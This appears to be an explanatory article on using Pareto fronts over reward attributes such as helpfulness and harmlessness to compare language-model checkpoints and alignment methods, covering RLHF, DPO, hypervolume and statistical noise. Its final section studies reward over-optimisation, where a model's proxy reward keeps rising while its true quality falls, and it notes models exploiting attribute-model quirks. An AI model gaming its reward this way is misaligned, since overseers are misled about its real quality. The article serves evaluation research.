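# Pareto fronts across reward attributes as a way to compare checkpoints and alignment methods

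## What a front over reward attributes shows and how one is drawn

A Pareto front over reward attributes shows how language models compare on several qualities at once. An attribute is a scored quality of a model's answers, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or factuality. Each model is a point on a plot with one axis per attribute. A model is on the front if no other model scores at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one. The method comes from multi-objective optimisation. Alignment researchers use it to compare training methods and checkpoints, which are a model's weights saved at different times during training.

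A single score is often not enough because the attributes conflict. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a model whose prompt includes the desired weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, and asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. The best of the three responses depends on who is asking and who is responsible for the response.

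### Preference training in brief

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it further on example questions with good answers, and preference training starts from the resulting SFT model. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in three steps: build the SFT model, train a reward model on human preferences, then optimise the SFT model against the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

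A reward model is usually a language model refitted to output a single number. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and training pushes the score of the answer they chose above the score of the other. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices. If two answers have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is

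$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, adding ten to every score doesn't change it. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) restates from earlier work that adding a different amount for each prompt doesn't change it either. A reward score therefore has no natural zero, and average scores on two different sets of prompts are not comparable.

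In the reinforcement learning step the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. If training pushes too hard against it, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. The usual restraint is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the SFT model's. Training then maximises the average of

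$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives that answer. The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is the KL divergence. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it started and a small one lets it chase reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the SFT model as the baseline for both. The same $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the SFT model.

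Preference weights are non-negative numbers, summing to one, that someone chooses to set how much each attribute counts. Weights of 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness combine two reward scores into one weighted sum (linear scalarisation), which ordinary RLHF can then optimise. Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) repeats the whole training run for each set of weights. Zhou and colleagues introduce a version of DPO for the same purpose.

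### Attribute models and win rates

Attribute models, rather than people, usually score the answers behind each point on such a plot. An attribute model is a reward model, classifier or AI judge that turns an answer into a score on one attribute. Each axis therefore measures whatever its attribute model responds to, which may differ from the axis label. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that each objective is "defined operationally by the reward model that scores it". Their harmlessness and helpfulness scores come from two reward models built on GPT-2 large, a small model by present standards. Their humour score comes from a public humour classifier that in practice favours short, casual replies over long explanations, so a model that scores higher on humour may only have become terser.

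Many studies use the same attribute models for training and testing, so the trained model may exploit their quirks. The natural way to check for this is with a held-out attribute model, which scores answers but was not used in training. Some studies also use a different type of scorer. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) trains against small public reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, then reports scores both from such reward models and from DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model acting as judge.

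The more familiar way to compare two models is the win rate. Both models answer the same prompts, a judge picks the better answer in each pair, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. If the judge prefers model A's answer on 120 of 200 prompts, A's win rate is 60%. The win rate depends on the opponent, so the same model can win 60% of the time against its own SFT model and 40% against a stronger model.

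A win rate also reflects how the judge weights the attributes. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), the win rates come from an AI judge told to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. Such a judge can mark down a model that gives up a little harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness, and a reader who would accept that trade cannot tell from the win rate that the model made it. The paper therefore also plots the two attributes separately.

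A win rate on a single attribute can serve as an axis of a front. Zhou and colleagues drew one of their fronts this way, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, with the SFT model as the opponent in every comparison. A single overall win rate does not show how a model does on each attribute.

### Dominance and the front

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and strictly better on at least one. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024) defines the front of a finite set of score vectors as the vectors that no other vector in the set dominates. Five invented models illustrate this, with higher scores being better.

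| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 3 |
| E | 8 | 2 |

Model A has the highest harmlessness score, so no model dominates it. To dominate B, a model would need at least 5 on helpfulness and at least 7 on harmlessness, and no other model has both. B dominates C because it is better on both attributes. Only E matches D's helpfulness, and E is less harmless, so D is on the front and dominates E. The front is A, B and D.

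E is off the front even though it is far more helpful than B, which is on it. A model is dominated when another model scores at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one, but a dominated model can still outscore many models on the front on a single attribute. The front also depends on which models are compared. If a sixth model with scores of 6 and 8 were added, B would drop off the front even though its own scores had not changed.

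The table yields an empirical front, which consists of the non-dominated points among the models that were trained and tested. The true Pareto front consists of the attribute scores of all attainable models that no other attainable model dominates, and nobody knows where it lies for language models. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) points out that, in the general case, the true front often contains infinitely many policies (a policy is a model seen as a rule for choosing outputs), and each point that a team adds by MORLHF requires another training run. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) also observe in *Rewarded soups* that a better starting model, data, algorithm or settings could raise the scores, so "attainable" has no meaning until someone fixes a training procedure. An empirical front can therefore show that one tested model dominates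 another, but not that a model on the front is undominated among all attainable models.

### From test prompts to a plotted front

Drawing a front starts with a fixed set of test prompts. Every model must answer the same ones because the level of reward scores can shift from one prompt to the next without any change in meaning. With shared prompts, those shifts add the same amount to every model's average and cancel out of the comparison. The choice of prompts also determines which behavior the front measures. BeaverTails, a common dataset for this purpose, consists largely of sensitive, safety-relevant questions, so a front drawn on it gives little evidence of how the models handle everyday requests, such as one for a recipe.

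Lee and colleagues built everything on Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023. For two attributes, they used 11 settings of the preference weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. For three, they used 13 settings spread over the corners, edges and interior of the triangle of possible weights. They capped answers at 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, which limits how thorough a "helpful" answer can be.

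Each attribute model then scores each answer, and the scores are averaged over prompts to give one number per attribute for each model being compared. The same average harmlessness score can come from uniformly middling answers or from excellent ones with a few very bad exceptions, and the plot does not distinguish these cases. The scores also depend on chance, through the sampling of answers and the randomness of training, so a model that narrowly dominates another may not do so in a second run. Lee and colleagues repeated their measurements over five random seeds for this reason.

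The last step is to plot the averages and remove the dominated points. Zhou and colleagues trained models for safety at six settings of the weights, tested each one every tenth of an epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and left out of the figure any results that were not on a front. This makes the figure easier to read but hides how many checkpoints fell short. Keeping the dominated points can suggest that two attributes barely conflict, so there is little trade-off to plot. On a summarisation task, Lee and colleagues found that many of their settings produced dominated models, and attributed this to the two attribute models scoring answers almost independently of each other.

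Some plots add an axis for KL divergence. Zhou and colleagues treat low KL divergence as a separate objective because they consider a slight gain in reward not worth a much larger divergence. Other researchers reduce the front to one number, usually the hypervolume, which is the area or volume between the front and a chosen reference point.

### What the points on a curve have in common

Two curves that look alike can support different conclusions if their points represent different things. One plot in Rame and colleagues contains three kinds of curve. Its axes show scores from two reward models for news summaries, one for completeness and the other for factual accuracy.

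A curve can join models trained under different preference weights, as in MORLHF. If two methods share the same starting model, data, prompts and attribute models, a curve that lies outside the other is evidence that its method offers better trade-offs over the range of weights tested, as scored by those attribute models. Lee and colleagues' curve supports the same kind of conclusion, although its points come from a single model given eleven different instructions.

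Another kind of curve connects models made by interpolating weights. Rame and colleagues trained one model for each of two rewards, then averaged the models' weights in varying proportions, a technique they call rewarded soups. Every tested point on the curve is a working model, and producing them took only two training runs. The curve shows that someone can choose among these trade-offs after training. To investigate whether better trade-offs exist, the researchers needed the MORLHF curve for comparison.

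The plot also has lines joining successive checkpoints of single runs, which show how further training changed each attribute. If a late checkpoint scores lower than an early one on factual accuracy and no better on completeness, the early checkpoint dominates it. But a run that gains on one attribute and loses on the other does not prove that the two must conflict, because different data or a stronger KL penalty might have avoided the loss.

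A fourth kind of curve, not shown in that plot, connects unrelated released models from different developers. These models differ in size, data, training method and much else, so the line between two of them doesn't correspond to anything one can adjust. A buyer can use the curve to rule out a dominated model for a given use, but it can't show that a training method caused the difference. The same problem can arise within one paper. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* draws fronts for both Qwen3 and Gemma3 models. Methods are comparable within each family, but a gap between the families could come from the base models alone.

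The usefulness of Pareto fronts depends on two questions. The first is whether they reveal regressions that a single win rate hides. Paunova (2025) argues in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* that evaluation on a single metric can miss conflicts between objectives. In the invented table, for example, A and D both average 5.5, so a developer who replaced A with D would see no change in the average even though harmlessness fell from 9 to 3. How often this happens in real training runs, if at all, has to be measured. The second question is how much the choice of attribute models distorts the fronts, since the accuracy of every point depends on the models that scored it.

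## What the mathematics of fronts says about comparing models

### A win rate as a projection

A win rate can hide the difference between two models, just as the average of 5.5 did in the invented table. Suppose a judge scores each answer as 0.8 times its helpfulness plus 0.2 times its harmlessness, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two answers' scores into a probability of winning. Training produces an early and a late checkpoint, and each is compared with the SFT model, which scores 0 on both attributes.

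| Checkpoint | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | +0.5 | +0.1 | 0.42 | 60% |
| Late | +0.9 | −0.6 | 0.60 | 65% |

The late checkpoint wins more often, although it is less harmless than the SFT model. A developer who tracked only the win rate, which climbs from 50% to 60% to 65%, would release the late checkpoint. A plot with two axes shows that harmlessness rises slightly and then falls well below its starting point.

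The weighted sum projects every point on the plot onto a single line, so models that differ only at right angles to that line get the same score. Models at (0.6, 0.6) and (0.75, 0) would also win 65% of the time, so a reader who knows only the win rate can't tell a checkpoint that improved on both attributes from one that gave up harmlessness. With five attributes, the win rate measures one combination of them and doesn't show changes in the other four independent directions.

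The ranking also depends on the judge's weights. The late checkpoint is ahead only if helpfulness gets more than about 64% of the weight. A judge with equal weights would give the early checkpoint 57% and the late one 54%. An AI judge's weights are usually implicit in its training and instructions, so it is hard to check whether it gives helpfulness that much weight.

In this simple setting, a model that dominates another wins more than half of their comparisons, because its weighted sum is higher whenever all the weights are positive. This guarantee fails once scores vary between prompts. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens for large differences, so a terrible answer lowers the win rate little more than a bad one does. For example, a model might lead the SFT model by 0.5 on both attributes on nine prompts in ten and trail it by 6 on both attributes on the tenth. Its average is then 0.15 lower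 on each attribute, so the SFT model dominates it, but it still wins about 56% of their comparisons.

The mix of test prompts can also hide a loss. If a model wins 65% of comparisons on everyday prompts, which make up 90% of the test, and 30% on the sensitive prompts in the other 10%, its overall win rate is 61.5%. On a test of 200 prompts, the standard error of that figure (the typical size of its random error) is about 3.4 points, so a developer could not reliably tell it from 65%. Splitting the results would reveal the loss even on a test this small, because the 35-point gap between the two groups is about three times its standard error. A front drawn on the same mix of prompts would also dilute the loss, because attribute averages pool the prompts. A separate score for the sensitive prompts helps in both cases.

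### What weighted sums can and cannot find

MORLHF trains on a weighted sum of the same kind, which limits the models it can find. Suppose three models are attainable, with scores (0, 4), (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 0). If the first attribute has weight $w$, their weighted sums are $4(1-w)$, $1.5$ and $4w$. The larger of the first and third sums is always at least 2, so no weighting selects the middle model, even though neither of the others dominates it.

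*A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains geometrically why weighted sums reach all parts of a front only if the front is convex, which here means that it bulges outward with no dents. Each choice of weights amounts to sliding a straight line in from far away until it touches the attainable set, and a straight line cannot touch the bottom of a dent.

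Choosing between models at random fills the dents in the front. A system that sends each prompt to one of the two outer models by coin flip averages (2, 2), which dominates the middle model. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result for policies that may choose at random. Their attainable average scores form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents, and linear scalarisation can find every Pareto-optimal policy. If policies must be deterministic, always making the same choice in the same situation, linear scalarisation can miss some of the Pareto-optimal ones. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) finds the same flat-sided shape for long-run average costs. The corners of that front are deterministic policies, and each point on an edge is a random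 mix of two policies that differ in a single state.

Researchers disagree about whether this result carries over to language models. *Panacea* (2024) assumes a convex set of attainable scores and proves that sweeping the weights then recovers the whole front. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that in online reinforcement learning the map from a model's parameters to its scores is far from convex, so fixed weights miss parts of the front. The two positions concern different sets of policies. Language models choose words at random, and the set of all possible random policies is convex, but the subset that one network can represent may not be. Lee and colleagues call it an idealisation to assume that the policy class of any single parameterisation contains all its own mixtures. A gap in the middle of a MORLHF curve is therefore weak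 evidence that no model can attain those scores.

A developer can always create the mixture by hosting two models and routing requests between them at random. But (2, 2) is only the mixture's average score. If one model refuses most sensitive questions and the other answers them all, each user gets one extreme or the other. A single model at (1.5, 1.5) might answer with a warning every time, and some developers would reasonably prefer it despite its lower averages.

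Even on a convex front, evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced models, as Das and Dennis also explained. The weights set the slope of the sliding line, and a sharp corner is the best choice for a wide range of slopes. In the previous section's invented table, the front was A at (2, 9), B at (5, 7) and D at (8, 3). Model B has the highest weighted sum only when the weight on helpfulness is between 0.40 and 0.57. Of eleven evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1, five select D, four select A, one selects B and one leaves A and B tied. Eleven MORLHF runs could thus yield three distinct models.

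*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) corrects for this by choosing weights that divide the front into parts of equal length. To find them, the method estimates how fast the scores move along the front as the weight changes and adds up the distance travelled. Because the front is not known in advance, the method alternates between training at the current weights and updating the estimate. In tests that included language model alignment, it spread models more evenly along the front than the baselines did.

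Jiang and colleagues also give a condition under which sweeping the weights reaches the entire front. If each objective includes a KL penalty, the problem becomes strictly convex when restated in terms of how often the policy takes each action in each state, although it is not convex in the policy itself. Each choice of weights then has exactly one best policy. The guarantee assumes a training method that finds the exact optimum. It covers objectives with the KL penalty subtracted, so it does not directly apply to the many published fronts that plot raw rewards.

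Without the penalty, a flat stretch of the front causes another difficulty. Qiu and colleagues consider two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights, every random mix of the two has a weighted sum of 0.5, so training may end anywhere between them. Any other weights push it all the way to one end. They prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable score on each attribute:

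$$\max_i \; w_i \,(V_i^* - V_i)$$

Here $V_i^*$ is the best attainable score on attribute $i$ and $V_i$ is the model's score. (The full definition adds a small constant inside the bracket.) For the three models above, the best attainable score on each attribute is 4. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 2 for each outer model and 1.25 for the middle one, so this rule selects the middle model, which no weighted sum could select.

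Two methods trained with the same reward weights can still make different trade-offs. If both weight helpfulness and harmlessness equally, they may land on different parts of similar fronts, so that one looks more helpful and the other more harmless. Comparing the whole fronts avoids mistaking this difference in position for a difference between the fronts.

### Hypervolume and the reference point

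Two whole curves often cross, and then neither lies outside the other everywhere. Researchers who want a ranking anyway usually compute the hypervolume. In the notation of Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, turned around so that higher scores are better, the hypervolume of a set of models $S$ is

$$H(S) = \Lambda\left(\bigcup_{p \in S} [r, p]\right)$$

where $r$ is the reference point, $[r, p]$ is the box with opposite corners at $r$ and $p$, and $\Lambda$ is the area or volume. Overlapping parts of the boxes count once. With two attributes one can sort the models on the front by their first score and add up vertical strips. For models at (1, 4) and (4, 1) and a reference point at (0, 0), the first strip is 1 wide and 4 high and the second is 3 wide and 1 high, so the hypervolume is 7.

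Suppose two different fronts, P and Q, have all their points beyond the reference point, and for every point of Q, P contains a point that is at least as good on every attribute. P then has the larger hypervolume. This property explains the measure's popularity, and Guerreiro and colleagues note that only measures based on hypervolume have it. However, a larger hypervolume does not mean that one front lies outside the other, and when fronts cross, the ranking can depend on the reference point.

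| Reference point | Front {(1, 4), (4, 1)} | Front {(3, 3)} |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 7 | 9 |
| (−1, −1) | 16 | 16 |
| (−2, −2) | 27 | 25 |

Moving the reference point farther from the front adds a long strip along each axis, and the length of each strip depends on the best score on one attribute. A distant reference point therefore favours fronts with extreme models, and a close one favours balanced models. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives an example, where lower attribute scores are better, in which one set leads another in hypervolume by 44 to 40 with one reference point and trails it by 48 to 49 with another. The reference point also affects which models a developer would keep. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) analyses how the reference point changes the limited set of points that maximises hypervolume.

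*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes a common rule for choosing the reference point, which starts at the worst score on each attribute among the non-dominated solutions of all the methods and then moves outward by a tenth of the range. Solutions outside the reference point add nothing to the hypervolume. Lee and colleagues use a similar rule but take the worst score over every model tested, including dominated ones.

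That small difference matters when adding a poor baseline reverses the ranking of two methods whose own scores haven't changed, which can happen under the rule that counts dominated models. For the two fronts in the table, both rules put the reference point at (0.7, 0.7), and the single balanced model leads by 5.29 to 1.89. Suppose the researchers then add a third method whose only model scores (−2, −2). Every other model dominates it, so the non-dominated set and the common rule's reference point don't change. Under the rule that counts dominated models, the reference point moves to (−2.6, −2.6), and the two-model front leads by 34.56 to 31.36.

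Percentage gains in hypervolume also depend on the reference point. In the example above, the balanced model's hypervolume is 29% larger than the two-model front's when the reference point is (0, 0), 180% larger when it is (0.7, 0.7) and 7% smaller when it is (−2, −2). *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18.5% improvement in hypervolume on a safety task. A reader needs the reference point, and preferably the plotted front, to interpret such a figure.

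### Normalised versions and companion metrics

Raw hypervolume also depends on the units of each attribute. Doubling the scale of one axis doubles every hypervolume, which preserves rankings but means that numbers from different papers can't be compared. Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, describe an earlier measure that rescales each objective to its range on the best-known front, then divides the resulting hypervolume by that front's hypervolume. In their own work on generating circuit designs, they pool the solutions from all models and trials and use the non-dominated ones to approximate the true front.

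Pooling the two example fronts gives (1, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 1), with a hypervolume of 11 from the origin. The two-model front covers 64% of that hypervolume and the single model covers 82%. These percentages are easier to read than the raw hypervolumes of 7 and 9, but they still depend on the reference point. They are also relative to what this group of methods found, so they fall if a new method adds better models to the pool.

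*APEX* (2026), a study of text-to-image models, uses "hypervolume" in a narrower sense, to mean the product of a single model's normalised gains over the base model on four attributes. A loss on any attribute sets the result to zero. One model trained only to render text legibly scored zero because its aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.32 and its image quality from 4.07 to 4.06, even though its text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

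Using the starting model as the reference point in this way lets hypervolume flag regressions, which an ordinary reference point far below all the models does not. It doesn't show how large a regression is, however, since a loss of 0.01 and a collapse both give zero. Because *APEX* reports single runs, we also can't tell whether a loss of 0.01 would recur. A list of the changes on each attribute gives more information than their product.

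Other metrics measure how well a method serves people with different preference weights. Lee and colleagues report three. The inner product is the weighted sum that a user with given weights receives, averaged over a grid of weights. The minimum scalarised return is that sum for the worst-served weights. The preference gap is the difference in that sum between the best-served and worst-served weights. The results below are for the two example fronts, using eleven evenly spaced weights and giving each user the model that best suits their weights.

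| Metric | Front {(1, 4), (4, 1)} | Front {(3, 3)} |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product (higher is better) | 3.32 | 3.00 |
| Worst-served preference (higher is better) | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Preference gap (lower is better) | 1.50 | 0.00 |

The two-model front does better on average because users with strong preferences can have an extreme model. The single model does better for users who care about both attributes equally. Its gap is zero only because it gives everyone the same answers whatever weights they ask for. Lee and colleagues warn about this problem and interpret the gap only alongside the other measures and the front.

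They also prove that a method's average can improve while its worst case gets worse. If a method gains 0.1 for 90% of the weights and loses 0.1 for the 10% it already served worst, its average rises by 0.08 while its worst case falls by 0.1. In their summarisation results, the method from *Panacea* had the highest inner product of five methods, 0.67, but also the lowest score for the worst-served preference, −0.62, compared with between −0.28 and −0.18 for the other four.

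Percentage gains in the inner product are also a problem, because reward scores have no natural zero. Xie and colleagues report a 30.2% gain in the inner product on the same safety task. Adding 10 to every score would turn, for example, a rise from 1 to 1.3 into a rise from 11 to 11.3, which is less than 3%, though the absolute difference would stay the same.

*Beyond Compromise* adds measures of the front's shape. Inverted generational distance is the average distance from each point on a reference front to the nearest point a method found. Maximum spread measures how far the front extends, and preference compliance measures whether the model follows the weights the user requests. Two methods can rank differently on any of these measures, so a paper that reports only one doesn't show how the methods compare on the others.

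### Rescaling the scores

Dominance has an advantage over all these measures because it uses only the order of the models on each attribute. Replacing every average helpfulness score with its square root, its logarithm or any other increasing function can bend the plotted curve and make a dent appear or vanish, but the same models still dominate the same others, so the set of models on the front doesn't change. Rankings by hypervolume or inner product can change.

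Applying the function to each answer's score before averaging can change which model dominates. Suppose two models answer two prompts and tie on harmlessness. On helpfulness, the first scores 0 and 10, and the second scores 4 and 4. The first has the higher average, 5 against 4, so it dominates. If we take square roots first, the first model's scores become 0 and 3.16, which average 1.58, and the second model's become 2 and 2, which average 2. The second model now dominates, although the answers are the same and rank in the same order.

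Researchers make this choice whenever they use a classifier. Lee and colleagues score humour with the classifier's logit, which is unbounded, but they could have used the corresponding probability, which lies between 0 and 1. Two answers with logits of 6 and −1 average 2.5, which is higher than the average of two answers with logits of 2. When the logits are converted to probabilities, the first pair averages 0.63 and the second 0.88, so the order reverses. Averaging logits puts more weight on answers that are extremely funny by the classifier's standards, while averaging probabilities puts more weight on reliably passing as funny.

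Adding a constant to the scores or multiplying them by a positive number never changes which model dominates, because the averages change in the same way. For other functions, comparing the full distributions of scores shows whether the choice matters. One model's average stays at least as high under every increasing function exactly when, for every threshold, at least as many of its answers exceed the threshold. The model that scored 0 and 10 fails this test against the one that scored 4 and 4, since only one of its answers exceeds 2, while both of the other model's do. Counting which model scores higher on each prompt also removes the dependence on the choice of function, but it ignores how large each win is, and in this example each model wins once.

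Scale matters during training too. If one reward typically varies by 5 points between answers and another by 1, equal preference weights give the first reward about five times as much influence on which answers training reinforces. *APEX* calls this variance hijacking and found that text accuracy, which varies widely, crowded out the visual attributes under equal weights. Lee and colleagues note that when a method labels the better of two answers by weighted reward, the reward that varies most determines the label unless the rewards share a scale. Readers can therefore infer little about the balance between attributes from a point on a front labelled "equal weights" unless they know how the researchers scaled the rewards.

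### Noise and the number of attributes

The scores behind every front are estimates, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. On a test of 200 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3.5 points, so if all ten checkpoints had a true win rate of 50%, the best of them would appear to win about 55% of the time.

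Constructing a front selects in the same way on several attributes at once. If ten copies of one model were scored on two attributes with independent errors, the front would contain about three points on average. Every front over two attributes slopes downward by construction, so a reader could easily mistake this one for a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. More checkpoints make the problem worse, because each one is another chance for a lucky score.

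Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this problem in the tuning of ordinary machine learning models. Models that are Pareto-optimal on the data used to select them may not be Pareto-optimal on test data, and the paper proposes an evaluation protocol that accounts for this. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) is more reassuring, because it proves that, under its assumptions, the front found on a sample can approximate all the truly Pareto-optimal solutions. But some models on the sample's front may come close to a truly optimal one on only some of the objectives. In alignment, for example, a checkpoint could be truly helpful but have scored well on harmlessness by chance.

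More attributes make dominance rarer. If the scores on $k$ attributes are independent and two models are otherwise alike, each model has a $1/2^k$ chance of beating the other on every attribute, so the chance that neither dominates is $1 - 2^{1-k}$.

| Attributes | Chance that neither of two models dominates | Average number on the front out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 75% | 5.1 |
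| 5 | 94% | 8.1 |

With five attributes, being on the front does little to distinguish a model. A developer could also put almost any model there by adding an attribute on which it excels, such as brevity. Real attributes are not independent. Overlapping attributes make dominance more common, and conflicting ones make it rarer. For example, the harmlessness and helpfulness models of Lee and colleagues ranked only about a quarter of answer pairs the same way. Computing hypervolume also takes more computation as attributes are added, and Guerreiro and colleagues note that an efficient exact method for an arbitrary number of attributes is unlikely to exist.

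Choosing checkpoints by their scores tends to make them look better than they are. The most direct remedy is to pick the front on one set of prompts and then score the chosen checkpoints on a fresh set. Some of them will turn out to be dominated, and the new scores give a fairer estimate of how good the rest are. Fresh prompts do not correct for flaws in the attribute models.

Repeating training with different random seeds shows how much of a gap between methods comes from chance. On summarisation, Lee and colleagues' method had the highest hypervolume, 1.478 against 1.470 for the runner-up. The standard deviation of the method's hypervolume over five seeds was 0.111, more than ten times the gap, so the result does not show which method is better. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the method scored 10.59 against the same rival's 9.48, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so chance is unlikely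 to explain the gap.

Intervals are most useful on the difference between two models. Since both models answer the same prompts, a team can subtract their scores prompt by prompt before averaging, which removes the variation caused by differences in prompt difficulty. To support a claim of dominance, the intervals should rule out a loss on every attribute and show a gain on at least one. When two models are equal on an attribute, an interval can never rule out an arbitrarily small loss, so a team must decide beforehand how large a loss to tolerate. For a harmlessness score that tolerance might be 0.05, and an interval from −0.30 to +0.20 would then not rule out a regression, even though its midpoint of −0.05 is well within the noise.

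## Controlled tests where the true rewards are known

Fresh prompts and repeated seeds reduce the chance errors in a front, but they don't correct an attribute model that rewards the wrong thing. If a harmlessness model gives high scores to evasive answers, a larger test only measures evasiveness more precisely. Researchers can avoid this problem by treating an existing reward model's scores as the true measure of what people want. They use that reward model to label the better answer in each training pair, and again to score the new answers after training. Because its scores define the goal, only sampling error separates a plotted point from the trained model's true position.

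### Reward against KL divergence

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, applied this design to a single attribute. The task was to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. In each training pair, the preferred continuation was the one the classifier scored as more likely to be positive. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 large on film reviews to get an SFT model, then did 22 training runs with different methods and settings. Every 100 steps, they recorded the average reward and the KL divergence from the SFT model.

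Plotting reward against divergence gives a front on which higher reward and lower divergence are better. Comparing final rewards alone would favour whichever method had the loosest constraint on divergence. DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence, so it dominated proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

DPO also beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. That version had more information than DPO, which was told only which of two answers scored higher, and both methods aim at the same objective. PPO must therefore have done worse because it optimised that objective less well, and a better implementation might have narrowed the gap. Knowing the true rewards removes doubt about the axes, but the front still compares particular implementations. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) reused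 the sentiment task to compare DPO with a variant that accounts for how far apart the two answers' rewards are.

The summarisation and dialogue experiments had no true reward to plot, so they used win rates judged by GPT-4 instead. DPO won about 61% of comparisons against human-written summaries, and PPO won 57%. These win rates don't show how far each model had moved from its starting point.

### Proxy and gold rewards

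A developer using RLHF normally sees only the score from a learned reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far that score can differ from the true reward. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

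The tests used two forms of optimisation, PPO and best-of-$n$. Best-of-$n$ samples $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the language model unchanged. Its KL divergence from the original model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 3.2 for the best of 64 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

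$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. A larger $b$ makes the gains fade sooner, and larger proxies had smaller values of $b$. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$. The table shows an invented case with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, in which the proxy score equals $d$.

| $d$ | Proxy score | Gold score |
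|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.80 |

Suppose that helpfulness and harmlessness both follow this pattern over a training run. The proxy scores are (2, 2) for an early checkpoint and (4, 4) for a late one, so the late one appears to dominate. The gold scores are (1.2, 1.2) and (0.8, 0.8), so the early one actually dominates. A front drawn from the proxy scores would move outward even though the current model's true front had moved inward.

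Gao and colleagues observed a milder version of this. Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably change the gold score. A plot of proxy reward against KL divergence would therefore have made the penalty look like an improvement. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

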